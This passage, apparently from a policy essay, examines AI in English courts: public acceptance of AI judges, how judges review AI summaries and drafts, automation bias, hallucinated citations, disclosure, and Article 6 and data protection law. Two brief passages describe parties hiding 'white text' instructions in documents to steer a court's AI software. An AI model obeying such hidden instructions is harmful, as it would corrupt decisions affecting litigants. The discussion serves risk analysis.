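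There seem to be no British experiments of this kind, so the evidence from Britain comes from polls about AI in general. These offer little evidence that familiarity with AI has led to trust. In December 2025, YouGov found that 34% of British adults used AI frequently but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports another survey that month, of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 41% thought AI dangerous and did not want the public sector to use it at all.

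The British public has also become warier of AI. In 2023, 46% of Britons thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. By 2026, after three years in which millions of people started using AI, the figure had fallen to 38%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. But the question covers everything from search engines to self-driving cars, and someone who worries about deepfakes might still be happy for a machine to decide a parking dispute.

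People seem to see courts as one of the more worrying places to use AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which Germans rated 71 possible uses of AI and thought that deciding legal cases carried high risks and offered society little benefit. At the Supreme Court event where Reed spoke, Daniel Cameron of the pollsters Ipsos said that the British public "loves surveillance" but is very concerned that AI will replace human judgement.

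The gap could also close if people lose faith in human judges. Britons' confidence in their courts recently fell by more than ten points in a single year, the first drop that large in the years Gallup has tracked it. Record backlogs are one likely reason. A litigant who has waited two years for a hearing may care more about getting a decision soon than about whether a human makes it.

### Did anyone actually lose?

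Sumption's claim is about how people react to decisions against them, and most of this evidence doesn't test that. Yalcin and colleagues never told participants how the divorce ended, so they measured which judge people would prefer before knowing the outcome. The polls measure general trust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia come closest, because John always lost and participants thought the procedure less fair when an algorithm made the decision. But the participants had only read a page about John's loss and had lost nothing themselves.

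They were also rating fairness, which is different from acceptance. Someone can think a parking fine is unfair and still pay it. The half-point gap supports Sumption's conclusion only if people who think a procedure is less fair also resist its decisions more. Tyler's research supports that link for human authorities, but nobody seems to have shown how much compliance a court would lose by switching to a machine, so half a point might mean many more appeals or none.

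Vos observed in a lecture in Durham that it is also hard to assess how much confidence people in court have in the process, because about half of them lose. Suppose that 90% of winners are satisfied whoever decides, but that satisfaction among losers falls from 60% with a human judge to 40% with a machine. A survey of everybody would show a modest fall, from 75% to 65%, which would hide the fall of a third among losers. A useful survey would have to report losers separately.

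An imagined case leaves out most of what makes losing hard, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone who has lost her home may be far angrier at a machine than a participant who only reads about such a loss. Or she may be so upset that she hardly cares whether a judge or a machine decided the case. Imagined cases also rarely include the delay and expense of going to court, which make a machine attractive. A small builder who is owed £3,000 might accept a machine's decision tomorrow over a judge's decision next year, even if he would choose the judge when both were equally quick.

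A better test would give participants something real to lose. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) used a public good game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pool and a human or an algorithm can punish them. Researchers could extend such a game by letting punished players pay a small fee to appeal, which would measure acceptance by their behaviour. Even then, a fine in a game is much less serious than a prison sentence.

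The best evidence would come from real litigants. A court could offer AI decisions in small money claims to parties who volunteered, then randomly assign some of their cases to a human judge. It could compare how many losers in each group appealed and how many paid on time. Volunteers are probably more open to machines than most people, as are customers who use eBay's dispute system or choose an AI arbitrator, so the results would not carry over to a tenant who had no choice. The trial would still provide much better evidence than exists now. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) found that AI is spreading through the justice system in England and Wales faster than independent evidence about its effects on the public.

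The number of appeals would affect the court's workload as well as public confidence. If a machine decided 1,000 claims and 50 losers appealed to a human judge, the court would save a lot of time. If 600 appealed because they would not accept a machine's decision, judges would have to decide most of the cases anyway, and the parties in those cases would have waited longer.

### Vos changes his mind

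Vos once held a stronger version of Sumption's view, saying that people would never accept machines making emotional or peculiarly human decisions about their lives. In the Durham lecture, Vos (2025) called that statement "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some people might prefer a machine even in a dispute over children, but he was still "not convinced" that people would easily accept such decisions from a machine.

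His main evidence was an analogy. At school, he and his classmates debated whether cameras could ever enforce speed limits, and most of them thought the public would never accept it. Now people accept speed cameras, street cameras and even facial recognition. The example is a reminder that people are bad at predicting what they will get used to. But a speed camera only measures a fact, and a driver who disputes the reading can challenge it before a human in court, whereas Vos himself calls judicial decisions "the end of the road". The analogy fits the whiplash tariff better than the case of the ten-year-old whose parents live 200 miles apart.

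In his Edinburgh lecture of April 2026, Vos said that young people don't think justice has to come from "ageing humans" in dusty courtrooms, and that they don't share his audience's hostility to faster and cheaper decisions by machine. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that they will eventually come to think like their elders.

The only survey he cited in that part of the lecture was about where people get their news. Someone who gets her news from TikTok could still want a human judge to decide whether she keeps her children. He also said that "literally everyone" already asks a machine for legal advice before thinking of a lawyer, but the law reform charity JUSTICE puts the figure at one in six people with a legal problem (*One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*). Advice from a machine is also much easier to accept than orders from one, because people can ignore advice.

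Polls suggest that he is right about the direction. YouGov found that 34% of Britons aged 18 to 24 trusted AI in shops, against 14% of those aged 55 and over. The difference is large, but the question was about shops, not courts, and only a third of even the youngest adults said they trusted AI there. A single poll also can't show whether people's views will change as they age. A student with no property or children has little to lose in the County Court, and may feel differently at 40.

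Vos is more cautious about the near future than his remarks on the young suggest. He predicted in the same lecture that machine-made decisions would cause "high levels of dissatisfaction" unless courts introduced them very carefully and by consent. He thinks AI should at first decide routine cases only if both sides agree, but he expects people to agree automatically soon, once they see how much time and money it saves them. He and Sumption could both be right that the first people to lose a case before a machine will resent it, but they disagree about whether later losers will mind as much.

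### Would acceptance be enough?

The evidence gives some reason to expect resistance to machine decisions to fade. If people mainly doubt that machines are accurate and thorough, a good public track record could change their minds, at least where there is a right answer to check against. A court can show that a machine calculates arrears correctly, but it can't publish an error rate for decisions about where a child should live.

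Better explanations could help in both kinds of case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans imaginary decisions by public authorities, such as whether a child gets a place at a particular nursery. Decisions seemed fairer when the reasons dealt with the individual applicant than when they only stated the rules. This improved the perceived fairness of machine decisions more than that of human ones, and in some cases it practically closed the gap between them. Language models are very good at writing such individual reasons.

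Other evidence points towards a lasting preference for humans. The four doubts that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured explain about 70% of the gap in their study, and the rest may have nothing to do with performance. People also valued a comforting message less when they knew AI had written it, even though the words were the same. If someone who loses a case partly wants another person to have taken her seriously, a more accurate machine won't provide that. The British public has also grown more doubtful about AI while the technology has improved enormously.

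Low acceptance is a good reason for courts not to impose AI judges on people now, especially in family cases, where a court order works badly if a parent resents it. But it is a weak reason to rule out AI judges forever, because nobody knows how people who lose cases in 2050 will feel, and a rule that depends on public opinion has to change when opinion does. If most tenants and landlords came to prefer a machine, Sumption's argument about acceptance would favour using one.

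Even then, Sumption would probably not concede the point, and he could reasonably reply that people can accept unjust decisions. In medieval England, they accepted trial by ordeal, in which a priest might decide whether a man was guilty by looking at how a burn on his hand had healed. Their acceptance helped settle disputes but did not make the verdicts just. Chen and colleagues raise a modern version of this worry, that a cynical designer could give losers long hearings that never change the result, or soothing but untrue explanations. A court could also give untrue explanations unintentionally, because a model's account of its decision may not be the real reason for it.

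Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that a legal system's legitimacy depends both on getting the law right and on social acceptance that comes from trust. That seems right for the system as a whole, although a single decision can be legitimate when almost everybody hates it, as when a court acquits a notorious defendant because the evidence is weak. People who trust the courts tolerate such a verdict because they believe the judge had good reasons. A court that wanted the same tolerance for an AI judge would have to show that the machine's reasons were genuine and that an appeal could correct its mistakes, and a poll showing that people had stopped objecting would not prove either.

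## Who is deciding when AI prepares the material and a judge approves it?

In the fairness experiments, participants were satisfied once a human had the final say, even if that human barely looked at the machine's recommendation. That isn't enough for Sumption, who accepts AI-assisted decisions but rejects AI-made ones. His position works only if judges still decide cases themselves after AI has prepared the material, and if somebody can tell when they have stopped doing so.

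Vos thinks drawing this line is the hardest problem in the area. In a Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he pointed out that legal research programs can also answer the question of who should win. He added that AI produces its output far faster than a judge can check it.

### From a search to a recommended result

Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant on a ground that requires the judge to order eviction once the tenant owes three months' rent. The tenant has no lawyer. She says she paid one of the three months in cash, and complains that her boiler was broken all winter. The file is 300 pages long, and the judge can ask an AI tool for anything from a search to a recommended result.

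Using AI to search documents shapes the outcome least. Suppose the judge asks for every document about the cash payment and gets six. The tool misses a seventh, a text in which the tenant tells her sister "he's got his money now", because the message mentions neither cash nor rent. Nothing in the six reveals the gap, so the judge would have to try different searches or ask both sides what is missing. Older keyword searches are no safer. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, complains in Judicature that they tend to return both too much and too little. A language model is more likely than a keyword search to connect the tenant's text with the rent.

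A judge who works from a summary relies on somebody else's sense of what matters. "The tenant says she paid in cash but has no receipt" may be accurate and still leave out that she asked for a receipt and the landlord told her that friends didn't need one. To check for the "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" that Sumption wants, the judge would have to read the tenant's own words.

A tool that marks the important passages in her statement might help more. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025), 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or no help. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A dishonest party could also try to manipulate a summary. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) describes "white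 text", instructions that a party hides in a document for the software to read without the judge seeing them.

A chronology can favour whoever keeps better records. The landlord's ledger lists every missed payment, but the cash payment left no document, so the chronology may omit it. The judge would need to ask whose records each entry came from and which of the events the tenant describes are missing.

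A list of issues can lead a case to the wrong result even if nobody makes a factual mistake. The tool lists two questions, whether the tenant paid in cash and whether the landlord gave proper notice. It leaves out the boiler because the tenant described it as a grievance, not a legal claim. But English law can let a tenant set compensation for disrepair against her rent, which might bring her below three months' arrears. A judge who answered both listed questions correctly could still evict her wrongly. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* calls such framing choices "micro-judgments" and warns that badly designed AI can make them even harder to see. To notice the missing issue, the judge has to read the tenant's complaint and ask what legal claim a good lawyer would have drawn from it.

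Suggested findings go further, because the judge is testing a conclusion instead of forming one. The tool might propose that the tenant is unreliable because she gave two dates for the payment. A judge who watched her give evidence might remember that she corrected the first date herself as soon as she saw a calendar. The safest check is for the judge to write down a view of the evidence before reading the suggested findings.

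A draft judgment presents all these choices in confident prose. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100 and Claude 30, and the examiners found citations of provisions that did not exist. They warned that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models would very probably score higher, but the remaining mistakes are harder to spot in a better draft. The judge should also check the draft's tone, since writing that the landlord "explains" and the tenant "claims" favours the landlord.

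Finally, the tool can recommend a result, such as "order possession". The judge can accept this in a second, but to check it properly, the judge has to work out whether the law and evidence would also allow the opposite result, which is most of the work of deciding the case.

This order is only a rough guide, because it also matters when the judge sees the output. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. The draft probably affects the result less than a list of issues read before the hearing would. A rule that allowed summaries but banned drafts would therefore restrict the wrong use for a judge like him.

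Late drafting by AI still has a drawback. Judges sometimes find that a decision "won't write". When they try to set out their reasons, they discover that the reasons don't support it, and they change their minds. A judge who leaves the drafting to a model loses that warning, because the model can write a fluent judgment for either side.

### Do people check the advice they get?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Anchoring is a different effect, in which the first figure or answer people see pulls their own estimate towards it. In a German experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues (2006), legal professionals rolled loaded dice to set the sentence that a prosecutor would demand for an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave sentences averaging about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a three.

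More time should help a judge with automation bias, whose mistake is not checking the file. It may help an anchored judge less, because she can study the whole file and still reach a decision too close to the draft.

The experiment closest to a court's routine work comes from Los Angeles. Companies there that buy unpaid debts ask for default judgments, which a court can grant when the defendant never replies. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that marks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passage it used. They had 66 law students review cases with or without the tool, allowing ten minutes a case.

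The tool raised the students' accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut the average time for each requirement from about 49 seconds to 37. The students caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some on points that students without the tool got right. These are good results for AI assistance, but they are less reassuring about who was deciding, because the tool alone scored about 93%, averaging the paper's figures for each requirement. The students' review therefore added only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. On one requirement, whether the company was asking for more than it had originally claimed, students with the tool did slightly worse than the tool alone.

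The tool quoted its sources so that students could check it quickly, but citations can also make people less careful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 doctors who answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with the model.

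| Situation | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switches to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

The researchers seem to have sorted the answers by whether they had support rather than adding citations at random, so the supported and unsupported answers may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is worrying for courts, which usually guard against hallucination by insisting on a source. A model can cite a real precedent that doesn't support its point. A judge who only confirms that the case exists may trust a wrong conclusion more than if the model had cited nothing.

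*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and concludes that the evidence so far does not suggest judges rely on them too much. In the first randomised trial with real judges, those who saw the scores followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not change significantly. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentences faded over the years.

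The same may not hold for language models. A risk score gives the judge only a number, so the judge has to do all the writing anyway and ignoring the score adds no work. A judge who rejects a language model's finished draft has to write another one.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan were involved in testing JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani cases and statutes. Nearly 60% of the judges' prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the result and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to do much of the judge's own job, such as choosing the right decision or producing the reasoning. The share of cases affected may be different, and the researchers cannot tell how many of those answers became rulings. But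 the judges made these requests knowing that the platform kept a record of use, and many had taken a course about the risks. Training specific to the tool seems to have helped by moving judges towards narrower tasks, such as improving a text they had written.

Districts with a typical share of trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals did not rise. That is encouraging, but losing parties appeal only when they notice a mistake and can afford to challenge it, and nobody knows yet how many of the appeals will succeed. According to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), John Zeleznikow, an Australian professor of law and technology, accepts that the judges resolved more cases but says it is less clear that the quality of justice improved.

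### Rulings that went wrong

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings that contained misquotations and, as FedScoop reports, references to parties unconnected to the cases. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. In Mississippi, a clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as what Wingate called a "foundational drafting assistant" in a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

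Two federal judges told a Senate inquiry that rulings containing errors from their staff's use of AI had skipped their chambers' usual review (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025). Both judges had still signed the rulings (The Washington Times, 2025), and they withdrew them only after litigants pointed out the mistakes (ABA Journal, *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*).

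These errors were easy to catch because any party will notice a stranger's name in a ruling about their own case. But if a draft had left out the tenant's boiler, she might have assumed that the judge had considered it and found it unimportant. The known cases therefore give little idea of how often AI has affected a ruling, and judges already use it widely. In the survey of 112 federal judges that Minnesota Lawyer describes, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and about 22% used one regularly.

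Better models still hallucinate. According to Vos's lecture, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, still counts hallucination among AI's unsolved problems, though Briggs expects developers to fix it eventually. Until they do, a court choosing a model needs to know how often the model guesses instead of declining to answer, as well as how often it is right.

Two hypothetical models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one guesses on half of the remaining 200, it gives 100 false answers, while if the other guesses on 5% of them, it gives ten. A court should clearly prefer the second. Elliott Ash, who helped to build JudgeGPT, thinks the way to fix hallucinations is to attach models to a search tool that can verify sources, not just to make the models more intelligent. But Telkom University notes that the JudgeGPT researchers have not reported how often their tool hallucinates.

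Vos calls the usual argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed". In his view, a lawyer who gives a court a false citation has failed to check it and deserves the same blame whether it came from a pupil barrister or a machine. The English guidance already tells judges to check anything AI gives them before relying on it. Vos's argument is a good answer about who is to blame, but it is less useful for predicting how many errors will get through. That depends on how much checking people do, and Vos himself is pessimistic about that.

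### A thousand drafts

Later in the Sydney lecture, Vos imagined a judge presented with 1,000 decisions by a machine. Economic and time pressures, he said, would "inevitably lead to judicial approval". In an invented example, if 5% of the drafts (50) are wrong and the judge catches 60% of those, 30 get corrected and 20 wrong decisions stand. At three minutes a draft, the review takes 50 hours, or a little over a working week.

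If spending 30 minutes on each draft raised the share of errors caught to 90%, only five wrong decisions would stand, but the review would take 500 hours. Each of the 15 extra corrections would take 30 hours of a judge's time, and the judge would not know in advance which files needed the longer review. A court with a long backlog would find it very hard not to choose the three-minute review.

The quick review might still be better than what some litigants get now. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments granted by the Los Angeles court and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. At that rate, human reviewers without AI would let through 40 wrong decisions in every 1,000. Staff who have four minutes to review about 55 pages were already at risk of rubber-stamping before AI was introduced.

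As the technology improves, the judge's role shrinks. Suppose that only 1% of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that the judge relaxes because she finds so few mistakes, and catches 30% of them. Seven wrong decisions now stand instead of 20, so litigants as a group are better off. But the judge has changed only three results, and it would be odd to say that she decided the other 997. Sumption's line between assistance and replacement can disappear in this way without any court choosing to cross it, even as the results get better.

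A court could test how much AI drafts influence its judges. In a training exercise, it could give similar judges the same file with drafts that reach opposite results. If most of them approved whichever draft they received, the draft would be determining the outcome. The court could also include a few drafts with known mistakes among those a judge reviews and count how many she corrects. Either test would give better evidence than a judge's assurance that the decision was her own, because people are poor at noticing when an initial suggestion has influenced them.

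Keeping the decision with the judge is easier in some courts than in others. A judge who has spent three days listening to two parents argue about their daughter will have formed a view before seeing any AI draft. The risk that AI will in effect make the decision is greatest in cases that judges decide quickly on paper, which are also the ones where AI saves the most time.

### Who will be able to check?

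Checking also takes skill, and judges acquired that skill by doing the work that AI may now do for them. Briggs doubts that the public would still feel that a human judge had decided their case if the typical judge became "a reviewer rather than an initiator". He also questions whether such a judge could develop, or even keep, judicial skills.

Hilborne (2026) reports in *Sales* that Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, made the same argument about lawyers in November 2026. A junior lawyer who reads 50 cases learns which ones matter, and one who drafts a note learns from a senior colleague's criticism. A firm that gives this work to AI may become more productive this year but have nobody with good judgement in ten years. He also fears that judges' critical faculties will "atrophy" if they stop researching and writing. Courts would then insist that humans check AI's work while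 removing the training that enables them to do it.

His answer is to train some people without AI. Parts of legal education would require students to research, draft and reason for themselves, and firms would invest heavily in a smaller "expert cadre" able to supervise the machines. He thinks the same may apply to judges.

The problem he describes would develop slowly. English judges usually join the bench after many years in practice, so nearly all of today's judges learned to read a file before language models existed. The first generation to train with AI from the start may not reach the bench until the 2040s. That leaves time to prepare, but it also means a mistake made now will stay hidden for years. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether judges who use AI lose skills, so the prediction is based on a plausible account of how lawyers learn.

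The 1,000 drafts reveal a weakness in Sales's proposal. If fewer experts supervise more output, each has less time per case, and an excellent lawyer with three minutes may catch fewer mistakes than an average one with 30. The cadre would also need to keep deciding some cases from scratch after their training ended. A court could send judges a random share of files without AI material. It would save less time than it had hoped, but comparing those decisions with the AI-assisted ones would also show how much the drafts were influencing results.

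### What should a judge disclose?

The best English example of disclosure, and the first known, is the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *VP Evans (as executrix of HB Evans, deceased) & Ors v HMRC* (2025). The eleven appeals concerned offshore trusts and about £15 million of tax, but Judge Christopher McNall had to decide only which documents the tax authority should hand over. He wrote that he had used AI mainly to summarise the parties' documents, and that he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He also said that he had not used AI for legal research and that the evaluation of the arguments was "entirely mine".

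McNall chose a suitable case, because both sides had put their whole argument in writing and agreed to do without a hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The parties had written the submissions that he summarised, so they could tell from his decision whether he had missed a point. But they could not see the summaries and had to take his word that he had checked them.

The main argument against requiring disclosure is that, as he noted, judges are not generally obliged to describe their research or preparation. A judge doesn't have to reveal that an assistant wrote a first summary of the file, and it may seem arbitrary to treat software differently. Disclosure could also encourage pointless appeals, with losing parties attacking the use of a summary because they cannot attack the reasoning. If every judgment ended with the same sentence about AI, people would soon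 stop reading it. Some judges might also give up useful tools to avoid arguments about their use.

An AI model is less like a judge's assistant than it seems. A judge knows her assistant, can ask why he left something out, and usually has only one or two. A single model could prepare files for every court in the country, so a flaw in how it treats tenants without lawyers would affect thousands of cases, and no single judge would see the pattern. Lawyers and researchers could find it only if they knew which cases had involved the model.

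Disclosure also lets litigants check the work, and they have the best reason to do so. Litigants, not the courts, found the errors in the two American rulings. Briggs wants "complete transparency" for a broader reason, to keep what happens behind the scenes in line with what the public expects. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that courts can be this open without losing much acceptance. But the disclosure has to be detailed, because "a judge reviewed this" would reassure people however brief the review was.

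What a judge should reveal depends on how far the tool could have affected the result. Announcing a spelling check or an ordinary search would tell the parties almost nothing. If the tool has prepared a summary, chronology or list of issues that the judge will read before deciding, the most useful step would be to show it to both sides in advance and ask what is missing. Lawyers already exchange chronologies and lists of issues, so this would add little work in many cases. The tenant could say straight away that the summary did not mention her boiler. Parties might waste time quarrelling over wording, but a short deadline and a page limit would contain that.

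Suggested findings and draft judgments are harder to deal with. Showing them to the parties before the decision would invite each side to argue the case again by disputing what the AI had written. It would be more practical for the judge to state in the judgment that AI had prepared a draft, and whether she had reached a decision before reading it. Having to disclose this publicly would give her a good reason to decide first.

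Any such rule covers only the uses the judge knows about. Neals could not have disclosed his intern's use of ChatGPT, because the intern had not told him about it. Court software that records its own use automatically, as Brazil requires, would help with approved tools, but it would not have recorded an intern using a public chatbot.

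## Does the law require a human judge?

Lord Sumption's article is about what courts ought to do. The law in England and Wales already meets his main demand, because only people can hold the offices that carry a judge's powers. It is less clear whether Parliament could give those powers to a machine. The main obstacle would be Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998.

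### Could an AI system meet Article 6?

Article 6 gives everyone the right to a fair, public and reasonably prompt hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It covers criminal charges and disputes about civil rights, so it protects both the addict awaiting sentence and the tenant facing eviction. Vos thinks an AI system could "probably never" be such a tribunal, though he said in Sydney that some people disagree. No court seems to have ruled on the question, so both sides have to argue from cases about human judges.

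The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a tribunal is independent by looking at how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the tribunal appears independent. Scotland's criminal appeal court applied these ideas in *Starrs v Ruxton* (1999) to temporary sheriffs, judges who served on one-year appointments. The Lord Advocate, who runs Scotland's prosecutions, strongly influenced whether they kept their posts. The court held that the temporary sheriffs were not independent, although nobody had shown that any of them had given in to pressure.

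A model run by HMCTS would have a similar problem. HMCTS is part of the Ministry of Justice, and the government is often a party to cases, for example when someone appeals against a refusal of asylum. An official who could reword the model's instructions overnight would have more control over it than anyone had over a temporary sheriff. The company that built the model might have even more control. Briggs points out that a few large corporations, mainly American, own the platforms behind AI legal services. Unlike judges, who swear an oath, these corporations owe no loyalty to the UK.

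Parliament could address much of this by giving the model something like a judge's security of tenure. It could freeze the model, let only a panel of judges approve changes, and require the panel to publish each one. The prospect of promotion couldn't influence a frozen model, so in that respect it might be more independent than some judges. But the law changes every year, so somebody would have to keep updating the model, and each update would be another chance to influence its decisions.

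To be impartial, a judge must not be biased or appear to be. English courts test for apparent bias by asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. A model has no shares in the landlord's company and no past marriage that could prejudice it against the mother in a custody case, but it may have picked up a bias against tenants who fall behind with the rent from its training text.

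Vos replies that people are biased too, and that we should watch for bias in both people and AI. That is fair, but courts can give a case to another judge if, for example, the first one used to work for the landlord involved. That remedy might not work for a model, because if every court uses the same one, there is no other judge to take the case.

On the other hand, a model is much easier to test for bias. Researchers could run the tenant's case a thousand times, changing only her name or nationality, and measure the difference in outcomes, which nobody can do with a human judge. An observer who had seen good results from such tests might reasonably worry less about bias in the model than in the average judge, so impartiality looks like the part of Article 6 that an AI system could most easily satisfy.

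The words "established by law" rule out an AI judge today. The County Courts Act 1984, for example, lists the office-holders who count as judges of the County Court, such as circuit judges and district judges. The list does not include software, though Parliament could amend it.

The word "tribunal" is harder. The Strasbourg court has usually defined a tribunal by its function, which is to decide disputes by applying the law after a set procedure. A machine could do that. But the court went further in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), where a minister had appointed four appeal judges in place of candidates whom an expert committee had ranked higher. It held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes technical competence and moral integrity.

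An exam could test a model's competence, but it is unclear what moral integrity would mean for software. A supporter of AI judges might say that a model has integrity if it keeps following the law when a party tries to manipulate it, such as by hiding instructions in a document. An opponent could reply that only someone who can be tempted, and be held responsible for giving in, can have integrity. The Icelandic case cannot settle this, because the judges were considering a minister's favouritism, not AI. The Strasbourg court also interprets the Convention as a "living instrument", in the light of present conditions, so its view in 2050 may differ from what it would hold now.

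Vos's view is probably right about any system a court could buy today. It is less convincing as a prediction about all future systems. The worries about independence and bias concern how people would build and control the model, and good legislation could reduce them. Only the argument about integrity applies to every possible machine, and it depends on a few words from a case about a different issue.

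### What would Parliament have to do?

Vos is more certain that judges could not make this change themselves. He regards the right to a human decision in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases as so entrenched that changing it would "incontrovertibly" need legislation. Legislation would be needed even for a personal injury claim in which both sides wanted a machine to assess the damages in minutes.

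An Act of Parliament would meet the requirement that a tribunal be "established by law", but Parliament couldn't make a machine independent or impartial just by declaring that it was. If a losing party challenged the Act, British courts would first try to interpret it in a way that fits Article 6. If they failed, they could declare the two incompatible, but they could not strike the Act down. The party could then take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the UK under international law. So Parliament could create a valid AI judge in domestic law even if Vos is right about Article 6, but the UK would be in breach of the Convention until it changed the law or left the Convention.

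Vos expects legislation to take time and to cause serious disagreement, for example about whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. The history of online courts suggests he is right about the time. In 2016, Briggs recommended a committee to write the rules for these courts. Parliament did not pass the Act that created the committee until 2022, and by May 2026 the committee had still not issued any rules.

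The right of appeal could also affect whether a scheme satisfies Article 6. The Strasbourg court allows officials who are not independent to decide some disputes about people's rights, such as planning disputes, as long as a court with sufficient powers can review the decision. It has been stricter with ordinary courts, holding in *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984) that a criminal court had to be impartial from the start, even though the defendant could appeal.

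Parliament might therefore find it easier not to call the machine a court. The machine could issue an administrative decision on a £300 debt, and either side could then ask a judge to hear the dispute afresh. People can also agree to give up some of their Article 6 rights, as businesses do when they choose arbitration.

### Does data protection law give people a right to a human?

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer made alone and that had legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions included cases where the person had explicitly consented or another law authorised the decision. Even then, people could give their views, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene, as LOTI, which helps London's councils use technology, explains in *Humans in the lead* (2026).

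On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. As the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law now mostly allows these automated decisions with safeguards, instead of banning them with narrow exceptions. A footnote to Vos's lecture that August still quoted the old article as a source of uncertainty in the UK.

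A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use "special category" data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* warned that the Bill would remove the old right for all other decisions. If a machine decided whether to evict the tenant using only the rent ledger, the new articles would generally allow it, provided she could challenge the decision and ask for a human to review it. If her illness played even a small part, the decision would need either her explicit consent or a legal basis supported by a substantial public interest.

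The new law also includes a definition relevant to Sumption's distinction between assisting judges and replacing them. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A signature alone would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. LOTI advises that human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

However, ministers may end up deciding what "meaningful" means. The part of the Data Protection Act headed *automated individual decisionmaking* (2018) sets matching rules for law enforcement bodies, and it lets a minister specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister with a large backlog might be tempted to count a three-minute review as meaningful.

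Whether all this applies to judges is complicated. The UK GDPR covers courts, but under the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 20 UK GDPR*, the data protection regulator does not supervise them when they act judicially. This is meant to protect judges' independence. Sir Mark Warby, a Court of Appeal judge, notes that the GDPR also exempts judges from its general ban on processing special category data.

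The Data Protection Act contains a further exemption, under the heading *Judicial appointments, judicial independence and judicial proceedings* (2018), that frees judges from duties such as giving people copies of their data. According to a note by Hailsham Chambers (2023), the High Court held in *X v Transcription Agency* (2023) that the exemption covers all judicial functions, not just writing judgments. But when Parliament passed the exemption, it restricted only Articles 13 to 21 and 34, not Article 22.

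The rules on automated decisions therefore probably apply to courts, although nobody seems to have tested this. A tenant who suspected that a judge had rubber-stamped a machine's ruling could not expect the regulator to investigate, and would have to appeal or complain about the judge. At most, data protection law gives her a right to have a human look at the decision, which is much less than a right to have a judge hear her case. The law offers Sumption little support, and Parliament has just weakened it.

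### The judges' own rules

The clearest rules against AI-made decisions in England and Wales come from the judiciary. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) applies to judges, their clerks, their assistants and other support staff. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. They must not put private information into a public chatbot, and they should discuss with their staff how the staff use AI.

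The guidance also requires judges to "always read the underlying documents", because AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". This is close to Sumption's position, but nobody could follow the rule literally in the fraud trial with 400,000 documents. At one minute each, reading them would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The rule presumably means that judges must read the documents they rely on, which is sensible, but the AI can still influence which documents those are.

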